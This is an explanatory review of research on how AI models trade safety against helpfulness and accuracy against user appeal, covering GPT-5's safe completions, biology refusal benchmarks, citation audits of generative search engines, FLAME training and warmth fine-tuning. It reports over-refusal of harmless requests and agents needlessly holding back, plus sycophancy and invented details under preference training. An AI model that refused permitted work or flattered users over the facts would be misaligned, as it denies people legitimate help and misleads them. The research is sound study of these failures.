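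GPT-5 answered the engineering version of the fireworks question without giving currents, batteries or wire lengths. It referred the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data and certified firing systems, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. A professional might find this useful but would still need the figures, which o3 had supplied, so GPT-5 is less helpful to them than o3. The change could instead help people whose wording would have made o3 refuse.

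### The results by apparent intent

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair, with a setup like that of OpenAI's smaller model o4-mini, had the same architecture and amount of safety training and differed only in the method of that training. The other pair, o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, also differed in many other ways. The models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illegal activity.

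An automatic grader sorted the prompts by apparent intent and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. It then graded the safe answers for helpfulness, from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a full answer. The table compares the models trained with safe completions to those trained to refuse.

| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 against o3 |
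|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Unclear | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Harmful | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

The remaining unsafe answers were also less severe. On prompts with harmful intent, the most serious category of harm shrank the most, while on other prompts the main shift was from moderate harm to low or negligible harm. On another 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the same prompts, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and safe completion raised helpfulness by about half a point.

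In the controlled pair, safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, and Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. One would expect such failures from a reward that allows small violations in exchange for more help.

Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%.

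The controlled comparison is good evidence that part of the earlier loss in helpfulness came from the form of the rule. Of two models with the same design, the more helpful one was at least as safe overall. But the experiment changed the response modes and the reward together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

The average gain in helpfulness is also less impressive than it looks, since helpfulness rose most on apparently malicious prompts and only a little where the intent was harmless or unclear. This is partly because a refusal scores 2 on the helpfulness scale if it adds safety advice and 3 if it offers good alternatives, so a model can gain one or two points without providing any of the information requested. In one of OpenAI's training examples, a user asks whether they can pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The model explains that this is illegal and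 suggests saving up for a pair, which is better than a bare refusal but hardly what the user wanted. However, the grader tended to label some ambiguous prompts as malicious, so part of the gain probably benefited people with legitimate reasons for asking.

The automatic helpfulness scores also exclude unsafe answers. If o3 gives a fireworks technician the full figures and GPT-5 gives only general guidance, o3's answer is left out of its average, so the scores don't reflect how much more useful it was to the technician. The human reviewers compared every pair of answers, safe or not, and still preferred the new method for helpfulness, so the exclusion cannot explain the whole gain.

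Some loss would remain however well OpenAI trained the model, because the model does not know who is asking. A technician and a bomb-maker can send the same request, and any answer that gives the figures to one gives them to the other. Checking users' identities could reduce this loss by giving the system information it lacks. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) recommend this for biology in *BioTIER*, with some sensitive material available only to verified researchers. They add that the system would also have to verify users' intent, which is difficult.

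### Independent tests

OpenAI wrote the policy, chose the prompts and built the automatic graders, so outside tests matter. The closest is *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks and, like OpenAI, multiplies safety by helpfulness. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked first of 20 models with 0.56 out of 1, against an average of 0.42. No model can score highly on the malicious versions. GPT-5.4 also generated the prompts, which may have helped it.

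Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers to ambiguous requests were often unsafe when they stayed on the risky topic, because they could still reveal how something works or where it is vulnerable. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often. When a model safely answered both the harmless and the ambiguous version of a task, its answer to the ambiguous version scored only 0.04 lower on usefulness, although these may have been the easier tasks.

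Users also seem to prefer limited answers to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people evaluate responses and found that giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The reward models they tested undervalued such answers, so ordinary preference training would probably not produce many of them.

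The outside evidence for GPT-5 is weaker on biology. Marshall and colleagues, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 52 models on 398 dangerous prompts and 144 harmless ones. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the dangerous prompts and o3 refused 73.1%, so the safety gain that OpenAI reported did not appear. GPT-5 answered slightly more of the harmless prompts, about 98% or more, compared with between 95% and 98% for o3. The researchers counted any substantive answer to a dangerous prompt as a failure, even a partial one, so the test would not detect a reduction in severity.

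The next table combines results from *BioTIER* and *RefusalBench* for five models that were current in spring 2026.

| Model | Harmless protein-design requests refused | Harmless biology questions refused | Dangerous biology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | about 2% or less | 67.2% |
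| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 2–5% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | about 2% or less | 45.5% |

GPT-5.5 almost never refused the harmless questions in *BioTIER* but refused most of the harmless requests in *RefusalBench*. This is probably because many of the harmless *BioTIER* questions are short and conceptual, while *RefusalBench* asks for detailed design protocols. An over-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model was refusing.

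Over-refusal can also get worse from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless protein-design requests, less than half the rate of Opus 4.7. Both versions refused every request in the highest-risk group. Of the 23 prompts that only Opus 4.7 consistently refused, 21 were harmless, so almost all of the increase looks avoidable. Weidener and colleagues suspect that a filter in Anthropic's service was responsible, because 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy. If so, the increase is weak evidence of how Anthropic trained the models themselves.

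Filters can also work well. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. Nearly all of its refusals in July came from safeguards in Google's service; none had in May. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the dangerous questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

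Outside biology, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a care robot. The average model refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and models that carried out fewer harmful instructions did not refuse more harmless ones. *OR-Bench* had found a link between these two kinds of error, but the link is probably not a fixed property of language models. Excessive caution is still the more common error in some settings. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which tests whether AI agents go ahead with an action only when they should, models wrongly held back at 28.1% of opportunities and wrongly went ahead at 1.0%.

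### When truthfulness weakens refusals

The figures that o3 gave for igniting fireworks may have been accurate, but giving them still broke OpenAI's policy. Accuracy and rule compliance are separate goals, and Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that improving one can damage the other. When they adjusted the internal activity of small open models to make them more truthful, the models did better on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that GopherCite had struggled with, but also complied with more harmful requests. Stronger adjustments increased both effects.

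Mahmoud and colleagues traced the conflict to components that contribute to both false statements and refusals, so suppressing the false statements also weakens the refusals. They then developed a fine-tuning method that leaves the features linked to refusal unchanged. A model trained this way improved at the task it was learning and still refused harmful requests, which suggests that much of the conflict came from how the earlier techniques worked. It is unknown whether the same overlap exists in models the size of GPT-5.

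## Search engines that write cited answers: support against usefulness

A model required to cite sources can state only what some page supports. In early 2023 several companies offered search engines that write an answer and attach citations to it, much as GopherCite had attached quotations a year before. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people rate four of these engines and found that raters considered the ones with the most accurate citations the least useful. A later experiment that gave every answer the same sources found a much weaker conflict between accurate citation and usefulness.

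### How the audit counted citations

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement and included every sentence about the outside world, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic". A sentence counted as fully supported if a reader would still agree with it with the words "according to the cited pages" added.

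Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. A citation counts if its page supports the whole sentence. If no single page does, but the cited pages together do, then each citation that supports a part also counts. Write F for the number of citations that count in the first way, P for the number that count in the second, and N for all citations in the answer:

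precision = (F + P) / N

Suppose an answer has four sentences. The first says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each claim. Together the pages support the whole sentence, so it passes and both citations count. The second has one citation that fully supports it and another to an irrelevant page. The third has a single citation that supports only half of it, so the sentence fails and the citation doesn't count. The fourth has no citations. Two of the four sentences pass, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. The gap can be much larger. An answer with ten sentences and only one citation, which fully supports its sentence, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%.

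Many readers would not demand a source for every sentence. For *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026), people labelled 6,000 sentences to show where they wanted a citation. Models chose differently, partly because of patterns in their training data. Readers probably wouldn't look for some of the missing citations that lower recall.

### Four search engines in 2023

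The audit put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The queries included Google searches, Reddit questions, how-to queries, debate topics, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Paid raters first read each answer without its citations and rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that it was helpful and informative. They then opened the cited pages and judged how well these supported the answer. The answers date from February and March 2023, so the scores describe early products. The last column of the table gives BLEU, a measure of how closely an answer's wording matches that of its sources.

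| Engine | Perceived utility | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overlap with sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% | 28.6 |
| Average | 4.50 | 74.5% | 51.5% | 31.3 |

Citations fully supported about half of the sentences (recall), and about three quarters of the citations supported their sentence (precision). YouChat lowered the average recall because it seldom cited anything; the other three engines averaged 65%. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived utility, close to a perfect inverse relationship of −1.

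They suspect copying is the cause. If an engine copies a sentence from a page, the page nearly always supports it, but the sentence may not answer the question. One of the essay questions was "Is cooperation or competition the driving force guiding the evolution of society?" A web search returned pages mostly about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied statements from them, so its citations were accurate but its answer didn't address the question. An engine that strays further from its sources can more easily write something relevant, but the sources will support less of it.

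### How far the correlation can be trusted

The correlation of −0.96 comes from four pairs of averages. If precision and utility were unrelated, four points would still produce a correlation this strong about one time in twenty. Average utility also varies little, from 4.34 to 4.62 on a five-point scale. Without Bing Chat, the correlation weakens to −0.78, which is very weak evidence with only three points.

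Recall does not show the same pattern. Its correlation with utility is −0.53 across the four engines, but YouChat accounts for the negative sign. Among the other three, the correlation is +0.96. Liu and colleagues also combined precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean. Bing Chat, NeevaAI and perplexity.ai all scored between 69.8 and 70.9 on this measure, although their utility ratings covered most of the range across the four engines. Perplexity.ai thus seemed more useful than Bing Chat, with almost the same overall citation quality.

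The relationship reverses if one compares questions instead of engines. Across the paper's twelve sets of queries, average precision and perceived utility have a correlation of about +0.75. Both scores are high when a web page contains a ready answer and lower on essay questions. A lack of suitable sources therefore seems to hurt both support and usefulness, and accurate citation does not generally make an answer less useful.

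Copying is still a plausible explanation for Bing Chat's low ratings. YouChat's lead over Bing Chat in perceived utility averaged 0.35 points on the essay, debate, explanation and how-to questions, but 0.21 on the Google searches. This would make sense if copying does the most harm when no page answers the question directly. The explanation fits the other engines less well, since perplexity.ai copied least and had the second-highest precision.

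Raters also judged only how useful an answer seemed, before they had checked anything. They gave their highest ratings to YouChat, whose citations supported about one sentence in nine. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) describes other research in which such engines used overconfident language and tended to agree with biases in the question. Either habit could raise a rating without improving the answer. The audit also did not check whether the answers were true, so it did not directly compare accuracy with helpfulness.

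### Rewording the same sources more and more freely

The four engines differed in their search systems, their models and their design, any of which could have affected the ratings. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, removed most of these differences. For each query they started from one set of source quotations and varied how freely the answer reworded them. They define five kinds of answer:

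- An extractive answer is a list of passages, like a page of search results.
- A quoted answer joins word-for-word quotations with a few linking words.
- A paraphrased answer rewords the quotations without adding or removing information.
- An entailed answer may leave things out and draw conclusions, provided that everything in it follows from the sources.
- An abstractive answer may also add claims of the model's own, without citations.

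GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers and then rewrote each one in the three freer styles. The researchers also tested two systems that can look for citations after writing the answer. One was GPT-4 answering from memory, with a Google tool to find sources. The other was Google's Gemini chatbot with its "double-check" feature, in the version publicly available in August and September 2024.

Thirty-one raters evaluated answers to four types of queries: Google searches, requests to explain something to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several sources, and medical questions. They rated utility from 1 to 3 with the citation marks hidden. They then judged whether each sentence had full support, while a timer recorded how long they took. The paper shows utility mainly in charts, so the table describes it in words.

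| Kind of answer | Average words | Perceived utility | Sentences fully supported | Time to check a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 236 | Lowest | All, by design | No rewording to check |
| Quoted | 57 | Much higher | 90% | Baseline |
| Paraphrased | 60 | Slightly higher again | 89% | Over 40% longer |
| Entailed | 33 | Clearly higher | 85% | Longer than baseline |
| Abstractive | 38 | High | 76% | Longer than baseline |
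| GPT-4 from memory | 34 | High | 43% | About three times baseline |
| Gemini | 48 | Similar to entailed | 15% | Longer than entailed |

Worledge and colleagues report that utility rises by over 200% in total from extracts to GPT-4 answering from memory. A rating that runs from 1 to 3 can rise by at most 200%, so they may mean that utility more than doubled, or they may have rescaled the ratings.

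Much of the gain in usefulness did not require giving up support. In one example, a user asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer only described both directors. The entailed answer began with "No" and gave the two nationalities, which the same sources supported. In the researchers' samples, about a quarter of quoted answers received less than the top rating for utility, usually because they were too long, in the wrong style, or missing the conclusion the user wanted. In about 90% of these cases, the entailed version received the top rating. Having to keep the sources' wording therefore reduces usefulness more than having to stay within what the sources support.

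Rewording did little to lower citation precision either, which stayed between 95% and 100% for all the versions GPT-4 built from chosen quotations. This measure is more lenient than the one Liu and colleagues used, because a citation passes if it supports any one claim in the sentence. Even so, 11% of sampled citations failed for Gemini and 18% for GPT-4 answering from memory, usually because the cited page shared keywords with the sentence but didn't support it. Choosing the evidence first and then writing from it seems to avoid most of the conflict the 2023 audit found.

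Recall still fell from 90% for quoted answers to 85% for entailed ones, and to 76% once the model could add claims of its own. Rewording also made sentences slower to check, even when the citations fully supported them, because readers had to compare the paraphrase with the source's wording as well as check that the context had not changed the meaning. Better citations would not remove this extra work. Although the entailed answers were much shorter than the quoted ones, checking a whole answer took at least as long.

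Quoting a source doesn't guarantee that an answer is true either. One answer presented a claim about property rights in India as fact, although the claim came from a true-or-false quiz in the quoted source. GopherCite's quotations from advertising and fiction had the same weakness.

### Why Gemini lay inside the frontier

Gemini's answers seemed about as useful as the entailed ones, but only 15% of its sentences were fully supported, compared with 85% in the entailed answers. Readers also took longer to check Gemini's answers. Gemini was therefore well inside the Pareto frontier, meaning its answers could have been better supported without being less useful.

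Google could probably have improved Gemini by adding citations. About 70% of its sentences had none, and no sentence had more than one, although a sentence that combines facts often needs two or three. Raters judged utility with the citation marks hidden, so adding correct citations to the same text could not have lowered the utility score. Some sentences may have had no source to cite, though, and fixing those would have meant changing the text.

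The comparison was not entirely fair to Gemini. For each query, GPT-4 wrote ten quoted drafts, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks before GPT-4 rewrote it. They acknowledge that this method does not meet the cost and speed limits of a public product. For two of the four types of query, they also gave their method passages that should contain the answer. When it had to find its own sources, it declined 15% of sampled queries, compared with 4% for Gemini. With passages supplied, it declined none, while Gemini declined 14%. These advantages probably explain part of the gap in support, but not all of it. The study tested a 2024 product, so it is weak evidence of how well current search assistants cite.

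A system on the frontier would still have to choose which kind of answer to give. Worledge and colleagues recommend extracts or quotations for a lawyer searching case documents, where errors have serious consequences and the sources are already in a suitable form. They recommend paraphrased or entailed answers for explaining medical records to patients, who need simpler language as well as accuracy. They consider the medical case the hardest, because none of the five kinds of answer yet offers both high utility and easy checking.

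### How much text a citation should point to

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* that making models cite single sentences can make the citations worse, even if such short citations are quick to check. They divided documents into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences and asked four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, to answer questions and cite the blocks they relied on. Each model received the whole document. To keep the comparison fair, they compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text in total.

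The harmonic mean of citation precision and recall was lowest for the smallest blocks and usually highest for blocks of four to eight sentences. The best block size raised this score by 2% to 97% over the smallest blocks, with a median of 40%. The correctness of the answers hardly changed, with differences from −2.3% to +4.4% depending on the model. In one example, a model answered correctly but cited only the sentence that named Alberic III, missing the neighbouring sentences that stated the relationship in question. A block containing the whole passage supported the answer.

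The same model with the same document could therefore support its answers better without making them less correct, which would mean that the citation format caused the lost support. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because a block counts as precise if it contains anything relevant, and larger blocks are more likely to. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which this leniency does not affect, falls when blocks become very large. That explains why the largest blocks are not the best, but leniency may still have contributed to the improvement from one sentence to several, much of which comes from precision. For the largest model, on statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence blocks to 0.85 with sixteen-sentence ones.

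The study also did not measure how long people take to check each kind of citation. A reader given a paragraph has to find the relevant part, but models limited to citing single sentences often cited many of them. For statements citing 8 to 15 sentences, these models cited about nine separate ones, of which only 30–39% were relevant. One well-chosen sentence would probably be best for the reader, but the models often failed to choose it.

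### What readers and model judges reward

The raters in the 2023 audit could not see citations when they judged usefulness. In *Search Arena* (2025), users could see the citations when they chose between answers from newer models with web search. They tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant. The estimated effect on preference was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while contradictory citations had no significant effect. These results are correlations, so something else about heavily cited answers may have attracted users. Still, a model trained on these choices could learn to add irrelevant citations, which would raise its win rate and lower its precision.

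Using a model as the judge would not solve this. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) tested model judges that could not open the cited pages, and found that an answer's content influenced them more than its citations did. One judge, a reward model called Skywork, was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose answers with more citations. Training on its scores might discourage citation altogether. Neither kind of preference measures whether the citations support the answer, so developers would have to check and reward that separately.

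### Reading ease

An answer that combines many sources can also become harder to read. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025), 34 paid writers together produced 903 cited answers of about 250 words, and GPT-4o produced another 903 of the same length from the same search results. The researchers scored the texts for Flesch reading ease, which is lower for texts with longer sentences and words. The writers' answers scored around 50, roughly high-school level and the same as their sources. GPT-4o's answers scored just above 20, typical of university-level texts, although its sources were no harder. GPT-4o drew on 9.2 documents per answer, compared with the writers' 6.3, and packed them into fewer, longer statements.

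Readers, however, mostly preferred GPT-4o's answers. Gienapp and colleagues used pairwise comparisons by 420 people to grade the answers from 1 to 6. GPT-4o averaged 3.9 for how easy its answers were to follow and 4.2 for overall quality, while the human writers averaged 3.1 and 2.8. The formula doesn't measure how well a text is organised, which may matter more to readers than long words do. The human writers also copied more from their sources, especially in bulleted lists, where they tended to go through the documents in order while GPT-4o grouped its points by topic.

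These grades do not show that readers understood GPT-4o's answers better, since nobody tested their comprehension. The judges also did not assess factual accuracy or compare the answers with their sources. An answer can be easy to follow and still hard to check, so reading ease is only one part of legibility.

### Showing the evidence on request

Most of these studies treat the answer as fixed text that has to serve both readers who want a quick summary and readers who want to check it. An interface can serve both by keeping the summary short and showing the evidence on request. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built one for answers to scientific questions. Clicking on a cited sentence splits it into separate claims, and selecting a claim shows how many passages support or contradict it. The reader can then read those passages, open the original paper at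 the right place, or follow a passage to the studies it cites.

Fifteen students experienced in reading research papers examined one claim with this interface and another with a tool for asking questions about the same papers, spending ten minutes on each. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who did not know which tool the student had used for each claim gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.00 with this interface and 2.87 with the other tool. The grades for factual correctness were 4.13 and 3.07. The students reported similar effort with both tools.

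Understanding improved without any change to the answer's text, so at least some of the difficulty of checking a fluent answer comes from how search engines present their evidence. But the study was small, and its task required participants to examine the sources, whereas most people using a search engine have no such reason to. The prototype is also too slow for public use, and the researchers had to find some of the papers by hand. The prototype looks for evidence only in the sources the answer cites and the studies those sources refer to, so if the search engine chose one-sided sources, a reader could check every claim carefully and still come away with a one-sided view.

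## FLAME and the warm-model experiment: when training to please lowers accuracy

Training a model to give answers that people like can make it less accurate. In 2024, researchers at Meta, the University of Waterloo and Carnegie Mellon University found two ways that ordinary training encourages false claims, and showed that choosing different training data prevents part of the damage. A later experiment at Oxford found that models trained to sound warm made more errors. Whether warmth caused the increase is disputed, because an October 2026 study found similar losses in models trained on the same kind of conversations with no warmth added.

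### Preference training aimed at facts

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* that preference training can make a model more accurate if the preferences are about facts. They had a model write several answers to each prompt, scored them with FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, and used DPO to favour the higher-scoring ones. This required no hand labelling. In a second version, they used the model's own confidence instead of Wikipedia. To measure it, they turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers and counted how often the most common one came up.

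The models had 7 billion parameters and are now old. The Llama-2 model trained with FActScore had a 58% lower share of false claims in biographies than Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat version, and a 40% lower share in answers to medical questions. It made 2.0 errors per biography instead of 6.4, but also fewer true claims, 17.1 instead of 19.0. On the medical questions, it made fewer errors and more true claims. Human fact-checkers confirmed a large improvement for Llama-1, the older of the two base models.

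The text became less pleasant to read. It had fewer casual phrases, and some biographies no longer told events in order. Tian and colleagues counted true and relevant claims but did not test whether the model still followed instructions in general, so their results can't show how much helpfulness the model lost in becoming more accurate.

### Why better-sourced answers made a model less accurate

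Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured both accuracy and helpfulness in *FLAME*. They began with a pilot study on biographies, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. To test whether training on more factual answers makes a model more factual, they had the model write biographies with the help of retrieved documents, then trained it on the results. For comparison, they also trained it on biographies it had written from memory.

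| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Prompted, with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on answers from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on answers with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, preferring its own more factual answers | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring answers with documents to answers from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

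Training on the better-sourced answers produced the less factual model, and the loss of accuracy was severe with DPO. This is probably because the model had access to the documents when it wrote the training answers but not when it was trained on them. For example, a training biography might give the year in which a minor actress left drama school. If that fact is new to the model, it is unlikely to memorise it from one example. But it can easily learn that a good biography includes such a date, and it will then include one in the next biography whether or not it has any basis for it.

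DPO made this worse by rewarding details the model would not have produced by itself, since these were the main difference between the paired answers. DPO helped when the model wrote both answers from its own memory and they differed in accuracy.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Lin and colleagues did not check which facts the model already knew, and answers written with documents may also differ in style. The gap after supervised fine-tuning is only 2.2 points, measured on 183 people, and is much easier to dismiss than the 18-point gap after DPO.

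Answers written by people carry the same risk, because the writers know things the model does not. In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 3,200 human-written answers. Before fine-tuning, when prompted with sample biographies, the model made 15.3 true and 13.5 false claims per biography. Afterwards it made 21.1 true and 26.8 false claims, so most of the additional claims were false.

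### How a preference for detail adds errors

The next stage of ordinary training added more errors. As is common, Lin and colleagues had the fine-tuned model grade its own answers to new prompts, then used the grades as preferences for DPO. Long, detailed answers tended to get higher grades. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions, the average answer grew by 64%, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the new answers to the old ones 73% of the time. Biographies gained an average of 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones.

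A preference for detail does not always lower accuracy. On the 241 AlpacaEval prompts that ask for facts, the same training added slightly more true claims than false ones, and the FActScore rose from 38.6 to 41.6. The harm probably depends on how much the model knows that it hasn't already said. Once it has stated everything it knows about an obscure person, it can only make the biography longer by guessing.

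### FLAME's remedy

FLAME, short for "factuality-aware alignment", changes both stages of training, but only for prompts that need facts. The fine-tuned model first separates these prompts, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", from those that don't need facts, such as "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon".

For supervised fine-tuning, FLAME keeps the human-written answers to prompts that don't need facts. For the other prompts, it uses answers that the pretrained model itself generates after being shown five similar questions with human-written answers. The model can then learn the form of a good answer without learning to state facts it didn't learn in pretraining.

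For DPO, FLAME keeps the ordinary preference pairs and adds a second set for factual prompts. A checker similar to FActScore grades the accuracy of the model's answers, and the most and least accurate ones form a pair. FLAME discards the pair if the two answers' grades for following the instruction differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale, so that the factual pairs don't also teach the model to be more or less helpful.

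The table compares the results for the 70-billion-parameter model. The win rate is against standard training, and FAVA is another collection of factual prompts.

| Training | Win rate | FActScore, biographies | FActScore, AlpacaEval | FActScore, FAVA | True / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning only | 27.1% | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning and DPO | 50.0% | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
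| Standard fine-tuning, DPO for facts only | 40.8% | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| FLAME | 51.2% | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 66.2% | 33.2 | 39.3 | 47.5 | 23.4 / 43.6 |

FLAME produced more accurate answers than standard training on all three sets of prompts, and the judge rated them just as highly. Its biographies also contained slightly more true claims, so the gain in accuracy did not come from writing less. Standard training had therefore left the model well short of the best combination of accuracy and helpfulness it could reach, and part of the lost accuracy came from the data and the grading rather than from an unavoidable trade-off.

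Training on factual preferences alone reduced helpfulness (third row). Sorting the prompts also mattered. When Lin and colleagues applied the factual preferences to every prompt, including requests for stories and advice, the win rate dropped from 51.7% to 46.8%.

The training seems to have changed the model's writing more than its factual knowledge. All the models scored about the same on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. In the examples that Lin and colleagues examined, the standard model wrote a long biography of a little-known actress that was full of errors, while FLAME's model wrote a short one. FLAME's model still wrote at length about a well-known actor. This pattern is close to the ideal of dropping the least reliable claims first.

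FLAME did not recover all of the lost accuracy. More than half of the claims in its biographies were still false, and none of the trained models matched the FActScore of 53.1 that the pretrained model reached when prompted with sample biographies, although that model also wrote far less. The experiment covers one family of models from 2023, and Lin and colleagues are uncertain whether accuracy and helpfulness would conflict again in larger-scale training.

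### Models trained to sound warm

People like agreement as well as detail. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that preference training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are over-represented among those the reward model scores highest. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked whether a friendly tone could also increase sycophancy without any reward for agreeing.

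*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a preprint from July 2025, fine-tuned five models to sound warmer: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. The training data was 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT in which GPT-4o had rewritten the replies. Its instructions were to keep every factual detail and to add empathy, reassurance and an informal style, "as if speaking directly to a trusted friend".

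The researchers tested the models on trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical questions (MedQA) and requests to promote conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. Warmth training raised the rate by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.4 points, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

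In an example the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) published with the paper, someone asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models label this a hoax, but a warm model's answer begins by calling coughing "an interesting response".

The accuracy gap between the warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model and grew to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, so the people most likely to want a warm reply may get the least accurate one. When the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the gap was 11 points, and it was 12.1 when the user also made an emotional remark.

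### Warmth or fine-tuning?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the warm models had lost general ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Answer length also explains little of the effect. Unlike the models in FLAME, the warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals, and adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

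The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, and were always lower than the warm models'. This suggests that neither the conversations nor the training procedure caused the warm models' extra errors. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, because its cold version needed a lower learning rate, but the two open models were trained with the same settings for both styles.

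However, a cold model is not a neutral control, because a blunt style could itself make a model more accurate and hide damage from the fine-tuning. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a neutral control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm rewrites of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had used, before training, after neutral training and after warm training.

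| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 / 65 / 65 | 66 / 64 / 60 | 59 / 57 / 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82 / 73 / 76 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 66 / 63 / 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 73 / 70 / 71 | 49 / 35 / 44 | 68 / 58 / 59 |

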